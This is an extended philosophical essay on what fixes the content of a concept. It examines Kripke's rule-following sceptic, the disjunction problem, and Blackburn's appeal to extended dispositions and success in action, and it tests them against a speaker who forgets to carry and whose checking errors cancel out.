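# What fixes the content of a concept: dispositions, success in action and the problem of error

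## Why mistakes are hard for a theory of content

In the philosophy of mind and language, a theory of content tries to explain what makes a concept, word or belief about one thing and not another. What it is about is its content, which determines whether a given use of it is correct. Many philosophers want to explain content without assuming any notion of meaning, so they appeal to causes, habits, or what a speaker would do in various circumstances. Mistakes are hard to account for because whatever gives a word its content must also make some uses of the word wrong.

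*The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) describes a speaker who sees a cow on a dark night, mistakes it for a horse, and calls it "horse". Anyone would say she has misapplied the word, because it means horse and the animal is a cow. But she is disposed to say "horse" both when she meets a horse and when she meets a cow like this one in the dark, so one could also conclude that her word means "horse or cow in the dark" and that what she said is true. A record of which animals prompt which words from her fits both interpretations equally well.

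Both sides agree about what she said and what was standing in front of her, but they disagree about the extension of her word, the set of things it correctly applies to.

### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its usual name, the disjunction problem. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces his discussion to *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (Fodor 1984). He was criticizing the idea that a mental symbol stands for whatever regularly causes it. On this view, if dogs regularly cause a certain symbol to occur in someone's thinking, the symbol means "dog". But a fox at a distance or in poor light causes the same symbol. If causing the symbol is enough to be part of what it means, then the symbol means "dog or fox", and the person who took the fox for a dog made no error.

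The same move works for any mistake, as Boghossian explains in *Naturalizing Content*. Applying a symbol falsely means applying it to something outside its extension, but on the simple causal view, the extension includes everything that can cause the symbol. So no one could apply the symbol falsely, and each apparent error with an ordinary word becomes a correct use of a disjunctive one.

### Kripke's challenge

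Two years before Fodor's paper, Saul Kripke had published a broader problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about what he took to be the central argument of Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose that every addition a speaker has ever done involved numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have said 5. He has no quarrel with the arithmetic, and he agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. His claim concerns what she meant by "+". Perhaps she has always used it for a function that Kripke calls "quus":

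> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer she has given so far is correct whether she meant addition or quus. The sceptic admits that it is absurd to suggest she meant quus. But if the suggestion is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he asks which one. He lets her cite anything about her behaviour or her mind. His doubt is about whether she meant anything definite, not about how she could find out what she meant, so he also grants her a perfect memory and faultless calculation.

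The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets two requirements for an answer. The fact she cites must make it true that she meant addition. It must also bear on what she should say now, so that 125 is the right answer to the new question and 5 is the wrong one.

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn calls a rule like quus a bent rule, meaning one that agrees with the ordinary rule on all the cases met so far and departs from it elsewhere. Bent rules are also easy to make up for words unrelated to numbers. Someone might apply "green" to green things until the year 2100 and to blue things after that, and until then nobody could tell her use from anyone else's. The puzzle also extends beyond public language. Boghossian argues that if people think in inner symbols, those symbols also have conditions of correct use, and the sceptic can ask about them as he asks about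 "+".

A concept has determinate content when the facts rule out every rival candidate for what it is about, including gerrymandered candidates, which are defined to fit the awkward cases. "Quus" and "horse or cow in the dark" are both gerrymandered, but quus differs from addition on questions the speaker has never faced, while "horse or cow in the dark" differs from "horse" in exactly the cases she gets wrong. A theory that rules out one of these candidates may not rule out the other, and the first reply most people would make to Kripke's sceptic has this defect.

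### The simple dispositional account

According to the dispositional reply, she would have said 125 if somebody had asked her for 68 + 57, and this was already a fact about her even though nobody ever had. A disposition is what a thing would do if certain conditions held, whether or not they ever do. A glass is fragile because it would shatter if a rock hit it, even if it never leaves the safety of a cupboard.

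This leads to the simple version of the dispositional account, which holds that how someone would use a word fixes what they mean by it. To mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer any "+" question with the sum. To mean quus is to be disposed to answer with the quus value, which is 5 for 68 + 57. Our speaker would say 125, so she does not mean quus.

This answers that particular bent rule quite well, and the idea applies well beyond arithmetic. Boghossian points out that causal theories of the kind Fodor discussed are also dispositional accounts, since they hold that "horse" means whatever property the speaker is disposed to apply it to. Kripke nevertheless rejects the dispositional account. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, Ginsborg (2011) distinguishes three objections in Kripke's text.

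**Dispositions are finite.** A speaker lives for a limited time, and some numbers are too long for her to take in, so there are sums she has no disposition to answer. A function could give the sum of any numbers she has some disposition to add, and 5 for all larger ones. Everything she would ever say fits this function as well as it fits addition. The account was meant to settle the whole extension of "+" (the correct answers for all pairs of numbers), but it settles only a finite part.

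The natural way to repair a dispositional theory is to ask what a person would answer under ideal conditions, with a longer life and a much larger brain. Kripke replies that nobody has any idea what a person with a brain stuffed with extra matter would do. She might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. If the theory's defender specifies that she would carry out her intention to add, he has assumed what he set out to explain.

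Boghossian thinks Kripke's objection is too quick. Physicists rely on laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if there were any, and we may likewise be entitled to say what a speaker would do under conditions she will never meet. But not every idealisation is allowed. A tortoise does not have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would overtake one if it were much bigger and faster. No one has a general account of which idealisations are legitimate, and Boghossian thinks Kripke has to show that this one is not. The objection therefore exposes a gap in the dispositional account but does not prove that the gap cannot be filled.

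**People are disposed to err.** Suppose a speaker regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. The simple account rules out the obvious description, that she means addition and gets these sums wrong. On that account, she means whatever function her answers fit. They don't fit addition, so she must mean some other function and compute it perfectly. A defender cannot reply that she was trying to give the sum and slipped, because the account is supposed to determine what she was trying to give.

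A person who habitually adds carelessly raises the same problem as the cow on the dark night. Imagining her with a longer life or a bigger brain doesn't help, since the numbers are small and she has all the time she needs. Ginsborg describes a more promising defence. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even though it doesn't dissolve in water that is already saturated. In the same way, a person could be disposed to give the sum while her habitual carelessness interferes. The comparison is only partly apt, because we know from chemistry what salt's disposition is and what counts as interference. The speaker has a habit of answering carefully and a habit of answering carelessly, and both are really hers. If the only reason to call the second one interference is that it leads to wrong answers, the defender has already assumed the distinction between right and wrong answers.

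**A disposition settles what someone will say, but not what she should say.** If our speaker means addition, she ought to answer 125 to 68 + 57, whether or not she does. Her disposition to answer 125 implies only that she will. In Ginsborg's example, when a sample of salt dissolves, we say that it has manifested its disposition, but we don't say that it has done what it ought to do.

Kripke regarded the objection from normativity as the most basic of the three, and it is also the most disputed. Guardo, in *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, complains that neither Kripke nor his followers ever set it out in full. In his own version, whatever fixes the correct use of a sentence must be able to motivate the speaker who uses it, so she must be able to know about it without inferring it from evidence. Nobody knows her own unexercised dispositions in that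 way. If the argument works, it counts against every dispositional account, however refined. But it depends heavily on the premise about motivation, which a dispositionalist may well reject.

Boghossian reads the "ought" in a weaker sense. For him, to call meaning normative is to say that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. If someone could specify, in acceptable terms, just those dispositions that track a word's extension, he does not find it obvious what would be left to explain. Ginsborg notes that he groups the second and third objections together and considers the second much more important. That ranking seems right, at least as the order in which to address them. Until an account can distinguish a speaker's mistakes from her correct uses, it does not identify any correct uses that she ought to have kept to.

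### Why error is the sharpest test

Anyone who explains content by a speaker's dispositions has to decide how to treat answers that look mistaken. One option is to count them all as correct, but this makes error impossible by definition. Wittgenstein remarked, and Boghossian repeats, that if whatever seems right to me is right, there is no sense in talking about "right".

The problem remains if the correct uses of "horse" are those that agree with the dispositions of the whole community rather than one speaker. Most of our errors are systematic. A cow that looks like a horse in bad light will fool anyone with eyes like ours. If one person mistakes it for a horse, Boghossian asks, what would stop 17,000 people like her from doing the same? The community's word would then mean "horse or cow", just as hers would.

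The other option is to exclude some of the speaker's answers, but then the theorist must say which ones. According to Boghossian, the theorist must identify a feature that a disposition has if and only if it is a disposition to use the word correctly, and must describe that feature without mentioning meaning, belief or correctness. "The answers she gives when she is not making a mistake" picks out the right answers but fails this requirement, because it relies on the idea of correctness.

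A popular proposal is that a concept's content depends only on what a thinker does under normal conditions, such as in good light and at a sensible distance, where nobody mistakes a fox for a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of Fodor's objections. First, even if only dogs cause the symbol in good light, it might mean "dog in good light" rather than "dog". Second, even if in good light the symbol does mean "dog", we still need to explain why it also means "dog" at dusk, when the mistakes happen.

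Boghossian has a more general argument against the approach. What people come to believe depends on what they already believe. Someone who sees a currawong, a black and white Australian bird, may think "magpie" even in perfect light, because he believes that magpies look like this or that there are no other birds in the area. Endlessly many background beliefs could have this effect, and a condition that made error impossible would have to exclude them all. But to specify which beliefs it excludes, we would have to say in non-semantic terms what it is for a belief to have a given content, which is the account we were looking for in the first place.

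According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no generally accepted way to distinguish the causes that fix a concept's content from those that do not. The cow example is therefore a fair test of any new proposal. A proposal can fail by missing a speaker's mistakes or by attributing mistakes to her that she has not made.

### Correction and success

Two proposals do not start from conditions under which nobody could go wrong. The first is based on how speakers correct themselves. The speaker who called the cow "horse" would probably take the word back and say "cow" once she had walked up to the animal. Blackburn's term "extended dispositions" covers these dispositions to check, withdraw and replace an answer, as well as the disposition to give it. Paul Coates, who also defends the dispositional view, likewise appeals to how a speaker regulates her own use of a word.

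The second idea explains content by success in action. If the speaker carries a saddle out to the animal because she believes it is a horse, her plan will work if it is one and will probably go badly if it is a cow. On Blackburn's success semantics, the conditions under which actions based on a belief succeed fix the condition under which the belief is true.

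## Blackburn's account, tested on a speaker who forgets to carry

In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) replied that Kripke (1982), in his objection from error, had left out a speaker's dispositions to check and replace her answers.

His proposal is that by "+" a speaker means the function that accords with her extended dispositions. A particular answer accords with them if it satisfies at least one of two clauses:

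> (i) she is disposed to give the answer and to stand by it after investigation; or
>
> (ii) she would accept the answer if she repeated procedures she is disposed to use, as many times as the sum requires, whether or not she is disposed to repeat them that often.

Clause (i) deals with mistakes, and clause (ii) with sums that are too long for her to finish.

### Dropping the carry

Kripke's example of a person disposed to make mistakes is someone who forgets to carry. When she works out 57 + 68, she adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5 and forgets the 1. Then she adds 5 and 6 to get 11, so her answer is 115. If she does this whenever a column comes to ten or more, her answers fit a function that adds each column separately, without carrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of 19 + 19, which comes to 28 under this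 function.

On the simple dispositional account, her first answers settle what she means, so she means the no-carry function and has made no mistake. But suppose she also checks her sums by subtraction. If 57 + 68 is 115, then 115 − 57 should be 68, but it is 58. She crosses out 115, works through the sum again, remembers to carry the 1 this time and gets 125. Since 125 − 57 is 68, she keeps the new answer. Likewise, she first gets 28 for 19 + 19, but 28 − 19 is 9, not 19, so she corrects it to 38.

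| Sum | Addition | No-carry function | Her first answer | The answer she stands by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 13 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 19 + 19 | 38 | 28 | 28 | 38 |
| 57 + 68 | 125 | 115 | 115 | 125 |

The function she means must give, for every pair of numbers, the answer she would stand by. The no-carry function gives 115 for 57 and 68, which she would not stand by, so this one sum rules it out. Addition gives the answer she would stand by in all three rows, and it will do so wherever her checks lead her to the sum. So she means addition, and 115 was a mistake.

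This reasoning doesn't assume that she was trying to add. We can also describe her check by subtraction without mentioning what she means by "−", though the check may seem illegitimate here because it only makes sense for someone who already means something by that sign. It is enough that she writes down one numeral, manipulates it in a certain way, arrives at a numeral that doesn't match the one in the question, and crosses out the first.

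The account also avoids a difficulty for theories that appeal to ideal conditions. Kripke supposes that his speaker forgets to carry even when she is well rested and in pleasant, uncluttered surroundings, so good conditions don't improve her answers. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, adds that good conditions vary between creatures. A creature might do its best arithmetic without sleep in a noisy, harshly lit room, and that would be an odd reason to say it couldn't mean addition. Blackburn's two clauses don't mention such conditions. The speaker can slip in the best of circumstances and still mean addition, provided that she would catch the mistake afterwards.

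Blackburn doesn't say what counts as an investigation or when it is over, so the verdict depends on the checks the speaker is disposed to make, and a speaker who also forgot to carry when checking would stand by 115. For the account to work, the "procedures" in clause (ii) must also include her checks. If they included only her usual way of adding columns, 115 would satisfy clause (ii) even though it fails clause (i), and the same sum would have two right answers.

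### Sums too large to finish

If she were given two numbers with a trillion digits each, adding them at one column a second would take her more than 30,000 years. She isn't disposed to give any answer, so clause (i) doesn't apply, and Kripke's objection from finitude returns. A function that differs from addition only on sums she couldn't finish would fit both her answers and her corrections.

Blackburn replies that dispositions aren't obviously finite. A brittle glass is disposed to break in an infinite number of places, at an infinite number of times, against all kinds of surfaces. It would break if someone banged it on a rock on Alpha Centauri, and we would still say so if scientists told us that any glass would decay before it got there. Similarly, each column of the trillion-digit sum is a small sum of a kind the speaker does every day. The answer she would accept is the one she would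 reach by doing more of the same, and Blackburn thinks her inability to keep going for that long is like the glass's inability to reach Alpha Centauri.

A sceptic could suggest that she is disposed to answer 8 to 3 + 5 only when the sum isn't part of a very large calculation. Blackburn compares this to the suggestion that the glass isn't brittle but "shmittle", where a shmittle thing breaks when struck except on certain occasions that nobody has observed. Anyone who takes that seriously doubts whether we can ever infer anything about unobserved occasions from observed ones. This is the old problem of induction, and it applies equally to the claim that the glass is brittle. So Kripke can't grant that people have dispositions and then use this doubt to show that their dispositions fail to pick out addition.

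In 1989, Boghossian found Kripke's argument from finitude unconvincing and cited Blackburn in support. By 2015, he had come to think that the argument worked and that the comparison with the glass failed. He agrees with Blackburn that a finite thing can have an infinitary disposition, but it doesn't follow that a speaker is disposed to answer any sum whatever. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine the speaker answering any sum, we have to give her powers she doesn't have. Boghossian points out that a Volkswagen Golf isn't disposed to overtake a Bentley just because it would do so if it had the power of a Ferrari.

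If he is right, the objection has nothing to do with induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* make explicit that the objection is that the speaker has no disposition for answering enormous sums, rather than that we can't know what her disposition is.

I think the comparison with the car is a little unfair to clause (ii). Someone who adds on paper only needs to keep two digits and a carry in mind at once, however long the numbers are. She lacks time and paper, which seems more like the glass's lack of transport than the Golf's lack of horsepower.

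 The comparison fits better when the numbers are so long that she couldn't take them in at all.

Boghossian considers a similar defence, on which some part of the speaker's brain contains the procedure for adding and would apply it to numbers of any size. He objects that this part of the brain will wear out like the rest of her, and that we can count its breakdown as an interruption only if we already know which procedure it was carrying out. He borrows Edward Stabler's example of a wire that passes on every electrical pulse until it fails after the fifty-seventh. Stabler would say that the wire computes the function whose output always equals its input, because it would have kept passing pulses if it had remained a conductor. But someone could equally treat conducting 57 pulses and then stopping as the wire's normal operation. On that view, the wire computes a bent function, and passing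 any further pulses would be a malfunction.

Clause (ii) involves a similar choice, since it treats the speaker's habits with columns as part of what she means and her death as an interruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection to the word "procedures". Using a procedure means following a rule, and the account was supposed to explain what makes it true that she follows one rule rather than another. Blackburn has shown that a finite speaker could have dispositions that cover infinitely many cases, but not that hers fit addition better than a function that differs from it only for sums she can't complete.

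### The bricklayer

Blackburn's second argument against bent rules is that the exception would affect a person's behaviour long before the exceptional case came up. Philosophers tend to imagine that a person who follows a bent rule is just like everyone else until then, but Blackburn thinks this hidden bent-rule follower is a fiction.

Suppose a foreman tells a bricklayer to add bricks to a stack two at a time, and the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to 1,000 and four at a time after that. He may well react to the order differently from someone who has understood it. For example, if he can't carry four bricks at once, he has a reason to complain before he has picked up the first pair.

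The example works because it relies on the fact that four bricks weigh more than two, which holds whatever anyone means, and not on what the bricklayer would say about his rule. Blackburn grants earlier in the paper that a speaker's explanations can't settle which rule she follows. If she insists that "+" has no exceptions, the sceptic can reply that she also means something bent by "exception".

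If the bricklayer's rule instead changes only after more bricks than anyone could lay, he will never have to carry four at a time. He therefore has no reason to complain, and he stacks his bricks just like the others. We might still discover his rule by asking what he would do if he got that far. But Boghossian's bent functions depart from addition only at numbers too large for a speaker to take in, so nobody could put the question to her in ordinary numerals. Shorter notation doesn't help much, because she would have to learn it through definitions, and the words in those definitions would need determinate meanings first.

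Blackburn's argument therefore works only against bent rules whose exceptions have consequences within the speaker's reach. He could reply that if nothing in a person's dispositions would reveal a distant exception, there is no reason to say that the person follows a bent rule. That is true, but it doesn't by itself provide a fact that makes the straight rule the one they follow.

The American philosopher David Lewis offers another possible answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that some properties are more natural than others and that, when a speaker's use fits several candidates, she means the most natural one. Quaddition, the function computed by someone who follows the quus rule, is less natural than addition because its definition needs an extra "or". This would rule out the distant exceptions, but it relies on something beyond the speaker's dispositions.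 Boghossian also doubts that any single notion of naturalness could apply to both physical properties and mathematical functions.

### Standards and faithfulness

Blackburn doesn't think dispositions would fully explain what it is to follow a rule, even if they did pick out a single function. In his view, they can provide standards for saying which function a speaker means, but they can't explain what it is for her to be faithful to the rule she has been following.

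The extended dispositions of the speaker who forgets to carry give us grounds for saying that she means addition and not the no-carry function. We can also predict from them that she will replace 115 with 125. But a change of answer isn't automatically a correction, since it could be a change of mind or of rule. Blackburn notes that there is nothing improper about deciding to use a word differently from today on. What she ought to say depends on her remaining faithful to the rule she followed yesterday, and he agrees with Kripke that describing her dispositions leaves that relation unexplained.

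Her own conviction that she is following a rule isn't enough either. Blackburn recalls a man described by Wittgenstein, who traces a line with one leg of a pair of dividers while the other leg draws a second line beside it. The man works very carefully and may believe that a rule guides his hand, but he keeps changing the gap between the legs in a way that looks random.

Boghossian has this claim in mind when he doubts that anything would be left to explain once the dispositions had given the right extension. One candidate he considers is that if "horse" means horse, a speaker ought to be motivated to apply it only to horses, which a report of her dispositions doesn't seem to imply. But he isn't convinced that every set of dispositions leaves this gap. If the relevant dispositions were those she has when her mind is working properly, and someone could explain "properly" without circularity,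 those dispositions might show how she should answer as well as how she does.

Guardo raises a different worry in *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*. He thinks the claim that a word has correct and incorrect uses is different from the claim that a rule governs it, though Blackburn treats them as the same at the start of his own paper. If a word could have correct uses without a rule governing it, an account of its meaning might not need to explain faithfulness.

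### Projectivism about rules

Blackburn's own explanation of faithfulness comes from David Hume. Hume thought that when we call an action wicked, we are reacting to it and talking as if the world contained something corresponding to our reaction, rather than describing a feature the action has independently of us. Blackburn calls this view projectivism. According to projectivism, "this is wicked" expresses the speaker's disapproval but doesn't report it, as it would if it meant "I disapprove of this".

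Blackburn suggests we treat judgements about rules in the same way. To say that the speaker means addition is to regard her as making judgements that can be true or false, and as answerable to a standard. We can tell from her dispositions when this attitude is appropriate, but the judgement doesn't just describe them. She can take the same attitude to herself. When she crosses out 115, she treats it as a mistake, not just as the first of two answers. Blackburn says the possibility of a mistake comes from the attitude she takes to what she is doing, and isn't in her head or in her behaviour.

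Blackburn also denies that this makes ordinary talk of meaning defective. He accepts, on Wittgenstein's behalf, the redundancy theory of truth, according to which "it is a fact that she means addition" adds nothing to "she means addition". Anyone who will say the second can therefore say the first. Kripke's Wittgenstein, by contrast, denies that there is any such fact.

Projectivism about meaning has a special difficulty. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about which sentences are true. The view then applies to everything anyone says, not just to talk about meaning. In his 1989 paper, Boghossian argues that this leads to a contradiction. The claim that some meaningful statements don't state facts requires a more substantial notion of truth than the redundancy theory provides, but if there are no facts about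 meaning, truth can't be a property of that kind.

Blackburn escapes part of this argument, because he doesn't conclude that there are no facts about meaning. He wants to explain our talk of rules without first assuming that such facts exist. However, the attitudes in his explanation must have content too. Regarding someone as an adder is different from regarding her as a quadder, and something has to account for the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to Allan Gibbard, who later tried to explain talk of meaning in terms of plans. Gibbard may assume facts about people's dispositions, but not plans that already have determinate content. Blackburn faces the same restriction, so projectivism can't supply the determinacy that clause (ii) fails to secure.

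### Whether a community would do better

Kripke's Wittgenstein holds that nothing about a speaker considered in isolation makes it true that she follows a rule, but that other people can accept her as meaning addition when her answers agree well enough with theirs. Blackburn argues that the sceptic can repeat his challenge about the community. A community has also done only a finite number of sums, and its members also die before they finish the longest ones. If one person could be following a bent rule, people who have happened to agree so far could be following different bent rules.

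Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive stages of one person's life. The sceptic asked what makes the speaker today faithful to the rule she followed yesterday, and he can also ask what makes one person faithful to the rule that another follows. If the community answers that its members simply see each other as following the same rule, the individual can say the same about her earlier self. The community can't rely on that answer if it isn't good enough for her.

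Agreement with other speakers isn't what makes an answer in arithmetic correct. If everyone else suddenly said that 57 + 68 was 5, the speaker would still be right to say 125. Blackburn imagines a case where agreement is the standard, an orchestra whose players have no scores and no memory of how the piece should go. A player who hits a C sharp while the others are playing a C major chord is wrong simply because she clashes with them.

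Boghossian, following Colin McGinn, reaches a similar conclusion from the way we judge each other. I might say that Jones means addition because his answers agree with mine. But if I knew that drink or old age had made me bad at adding, I wouldn't hold him to my answers. I am checking whether he gives the sum, and I use my own answers only as a guide to it.

Blackburn also discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man who has lived alone on an island since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. He can do it whenever he likes, perhaps with the help of some diagrams, so he isn't solving it by luck. Kripke says that when we describe him as following rules, we take him into our community and apply our criteria to him. Blackburn replies that we also use our own criteria when we say that there is a tree on the island, and the tree would be there whatever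 we thought. The islander had a technique before anyone described him. The speaker who forgets to carry could also live alone on an island, since she can find out without anyone's help that 115 − 57 is not 68.

### Why success matters

This leaves the question of when we can properly regard ourselves as following a rule that we might break. Blackburn's answer depends on what a practice is. He writes that a technique can be followed well or badly, and that a practice is "something in which success matters".

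Blackburn applies this to Wittgenstein's example of a diarist who writes down a sign whenever a certain private sensation returns. As the story is usually told, the diarist makes his entry and forgets about it. Nothing depends on whether he classified the sensation correctly, so it is easy to conclude that whatever seems right to him is right. But suppose he uses the diary to predict when the sensation will return, or to have more of the sensations he enjoys. Some predictions will fail, giving him reason to think he misclassified an earlier sensation. Blackburn says it would be ludicrous for someone with this aim to think that whatever seems right is right.

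Sums also have a use. If the speaker needs 57 tiles for one wall and 68 for another, and orders 115, she will run out with ten tiles still to lay. She then has a reason to go back over her addition, even if she had never thought to check it by subtraction.

The appeal to success in action is the pragmatist strand in the 1984 paper, and Blackburn later built a theory of reference on it. In the paper itself, success only gives thinkers a reason to treat their judgements as fallible and to correct them. The standards for saying which function a speaker means still come from her dispositions.

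## Speakers who would never correct the mistake

The speaker who forgets to carry catches her mistake because she subtracts better than she adds. Suppose a second speaker also forgets to carry, so he answers 115 to 57 + 68. Suppose he also makes a matching mistake when he subtracts. To check his answer, he takes 57 from 115. He can't take 7 from 5, so he borrows ten and takes 7 from 15, which leaves 8. He should now reduce the 11 on the left to 10, but he forgets and takes 5 from 11, which leaves 6. His result is 68, the number he added to 57, so he keeps 115.

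The two mistakes cancel out for any pair of numbers. When he adds, he writes down only the last digit of each column's total, except at the far left, where he writes the whole total. When he subtracts, he borrows ten whenever he needs it but doesn't reduce the next column, so each column gives him back the digit he added there. Every answer he gets by his own method therefore passes his check, while the right answer fails it whenever the sum involves a carry. If a friend suggests 125, he subtracts 57 from it, getting 8 from 15 − 7 and 7 from 12 − 5, and rejects her answer because the result is 78 rather than 68.

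But he does know how to count. If he puts out 57 bricks, adds another 68 and counts them all, he gets 125.

| How he investigates | What he makes of 115 | What he makes of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking away 57 on paper | 68 is left, so he accepts it | 78 is left, so he rejects it |
| Counting out bricks | There are ten bricks too many, so he rejects it | The count agrees, so he accepts it |

On Blackburn's account, an answer is correct if the speaker would stand by it after investigation. This speaker would stand by 115 after investigating on paper and by 125 after investigating with bricks. His dispositions therefore support both the no-carry function and addition, and the account doesn't determine which one he means until it specifies which procedure has authority.

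If he carried out both procedures to see which answer he would keep, his habits with columns and bricks would not determine how he reacted to the disagreement. He could count the bricks again, or redo the sum and get 115 again. He could decide that he had lost count, or that he has never known how to add.

### What he could mean by "+"

A dispositionalist could say that he means the no-carry function, since it fits everything he does on paper. In that case his written sums are all correct. If he orders 115 tiles for the two walls and runs out, his sum is still right, and his error is to think that "+" gives the number of tiles the walls need. This description is coherent, but it replaces an ordinary slip with a bizarre belief about tiles. It also means he could never find out that he had been adding wrongly. If somebody taught him to subtract properly, he would start to reject 115, and from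 then on he would mean addition. But his old answers were correct for what he meant when he gave them, so the lesson would have changed his meaning without exposing a mistake.

Another option is that he means nothing determinate. Both functions give 25 for 12 + 13, so he is right about that sum either way. For 57 + 68, however, neither answer he gives would be correct or incorrect. This may be tolerable for one man with odd habits, but many people use methods that give different answers to some sums. A shopkeeper might trust mental arithmetic and counting on her fingers equally, but always get 8 + 7 wrong in her head. She would then mean nothing determinate by "+" for that sum, although by any ordinary standard she knows how to add.

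Most people would say that the brick count takes precedence and that the speaker means addition. The dispositionalist has to explain why without saying that counting gives the right answer, because the account is supposed to determine which answer is right. Nor should counting always take precedence. A sensible person adding 6,800 bricks to 5,700 would trust a written sum over her own count. If counting takes precedence only for small piles, the speaker's written method settles the large sums, and he means a bent function that agrees with addition as far as he can count and drops the carry after that. Blackburn's second clause lets a speaker repeat a procedure more often than he ever would in practice, so it could extend the count to piles of any size, but it could extend the written method just as easily.

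Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, calls the general form of this objection the privilege argument. Anyone who thinks that some of a speaker's dispositions determine what a word refers to must explain, without relying on the idea of meaning, why those dispositions do so and others don't.

### The argument from background beliefs

A theorist could try to supply this explanation by describing circumstances in which a speaker can't go wrong, and then letting his answers in those circumstances decide. According to Boghossian, Fred Dretske chose the circumstances in which the speaker first acquired the word, while others chose those in which the mind works as evolution designed it to. Each proposal needs a description, O, that makes a statement of this form true for every concept R:

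> If O holds, a thinker will judge that something is R only if it is R.

The description has to exclude every possible mistake without mentioning meaning or belief. In his 1989 paper, Boghossian argues that no description can do this.

He begins with an objection that he doesn't rely on. A person in the right circumstances plausibly can't be wrong in applying some concepts, such as pain. For others, such as shape, the facts seem to be independent of anyone's judgement, so there is no reason to expect any circumstances to guarantee a true judgement. A theory that needs such circumstances for every concept therefore treats shape like pain. But some philosophers doubt that any facts are independent of our judgement, so he looks for an argument that they would also have to accept.

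His main argument, about the currawong and the magpie, rests on the claim that almost any experience can lead to almost any belief in someone with suitable other beliefs. A man could take the currawong for a magpie because he believes that the Pope is always right and that the Pope has called this bird a magpie. O would have to exclude an endless list of such beliefs, in terms that don't presuppose a theory of content.

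The speaker with matching errors faces the same problem. Rest, silence and plenty of paper make no difference to him, because he believes that his way of subtracting is correct. Blackburn appeals to investigation rather than ideal conditions, but what people conclude from an investigation depends on what else they believe. If this speaker believes that he tends to lose count with more than a hundred bricks, he will count 125 and still keep his sum of 115. If he trusts his counting, he may give up his sum. On Blackburn's account, the speaker's opinion of his own counting could then affect what he means by "+". Running out of tiles doesn't guarantee a correction either, since he may blame the supplier instead of his addition.

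Boghossian's argument is more a challenge than a proof, because a purely physical description of someone's brain might happen to exclude all the misleading beliefs without listing them. But nobody could tell that it did without knowing which physical states were which beliefs. The argument also assumes that a dispositional theory needs circumstances that rule out every mistake, and defenders of dispositional theories have tried to do without such circumstances.

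### Mistakes as interference

Kripke's objection from error assumes that if someone would answer 115, he isn't disposed to answer 125. Martin and Heil (1998), in *Rules and powers*, reject this assumption because interference can stop a disposition from having its usual effect. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give an example from David Lewis. A sorcerer stands ready to toughen a fragile glass the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile, even though it wouldn't break if struck. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink, because it removes the disposition just as it is about to take effect. A mask, or antidote, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as when steel plates drop around a fireplace when the fire gets too hot.

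If Martin and Heil are right, the speaker could be disposed to give the sum of 57 and 68 while his bad habits mask the disposition, much as saturated water keeps salt from dissolving.

The sorcerer and the steel plates are outside the things they interfere with. Handfield and Bird argue that this matters, using the example of Joon, who is lactose intolerant. When he drinks milk mixed with lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down, he has no symptoms, but he is still lactose intolerant, and the enzyme masks it. Jim's body produces the enzyme by itself, and we would say that he isn't lactose intolerant, rather than that he has a permanently masked intolerance. Handfield and Bird accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a temporary internal state can mask a disposition, so a drunk man may still be disposed to add. But if the interference is both internal and permanent, the disposition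 is absent. The speaker with matching errors is sober, and his habits with columns are as much a part of him as the enzyme is of Jim, so on this view he has no disposition to carry for those habits to mask.

Even if he has the disposition, he is also disposed to answer 115, and someone has to explain why only one of these dispositions shows which rule he follows. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. They consider the reply that one component of the brain contains the rule, as the processor of a pocket calculator might be able to add numbers too long for its display. But the same problem arises again, because we have to explain why the processor matters rather than the processor together with the display and memory. A defender might choose the part of our speaker's brain that counts bricks over the part that works through columns, but that is the same choice between procedures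 that we couldn't justify before. Handfield and Bird don't claim that the problem is unsolvable, and they mention evolutionary accounts of biological function as one place to look for a solution.

Schlosser (2010), in *The metaphysics of rule-following*, defends Martin and Heil with a case almost identical to ours. John forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 + 57. Adding on paper takes several smaller skills, and John uses most of them properly. His disposition to add is therefore at work even though it doesn't produce the correct sum, just as a sugar cube can dissolve partly. Schlosser thinks this answers the objection about internal masks, since a mask would have prevented the disposition from working at all.

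He turns to John's history to solve the privileging problem. John stops at red lights because he learned to. He also answers business emails within two days, which happens to comply with a company rule he has never heard of. Only the first habit is governed by a rule, because John acquired it by learning to conform to that rule. Likewise, if John acquired his skills by learning to add, he follows the rule for addition and fits the no-carry function only by coincidence.

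Schlosser sets questions about meaning aside, but his view is easy to extend to "+". If our speaker once learned to carry and later fell into the habit of not carrying, his answer of 115 is a mistake. It is less clear whether the answer is a mistake if he never learned to carry. He had lessons in addition, but Schlosser also requires that the lessons produce a disposition that conforms to the rule, and this speaker has no disposition to carry that his bad habit could interfere with.

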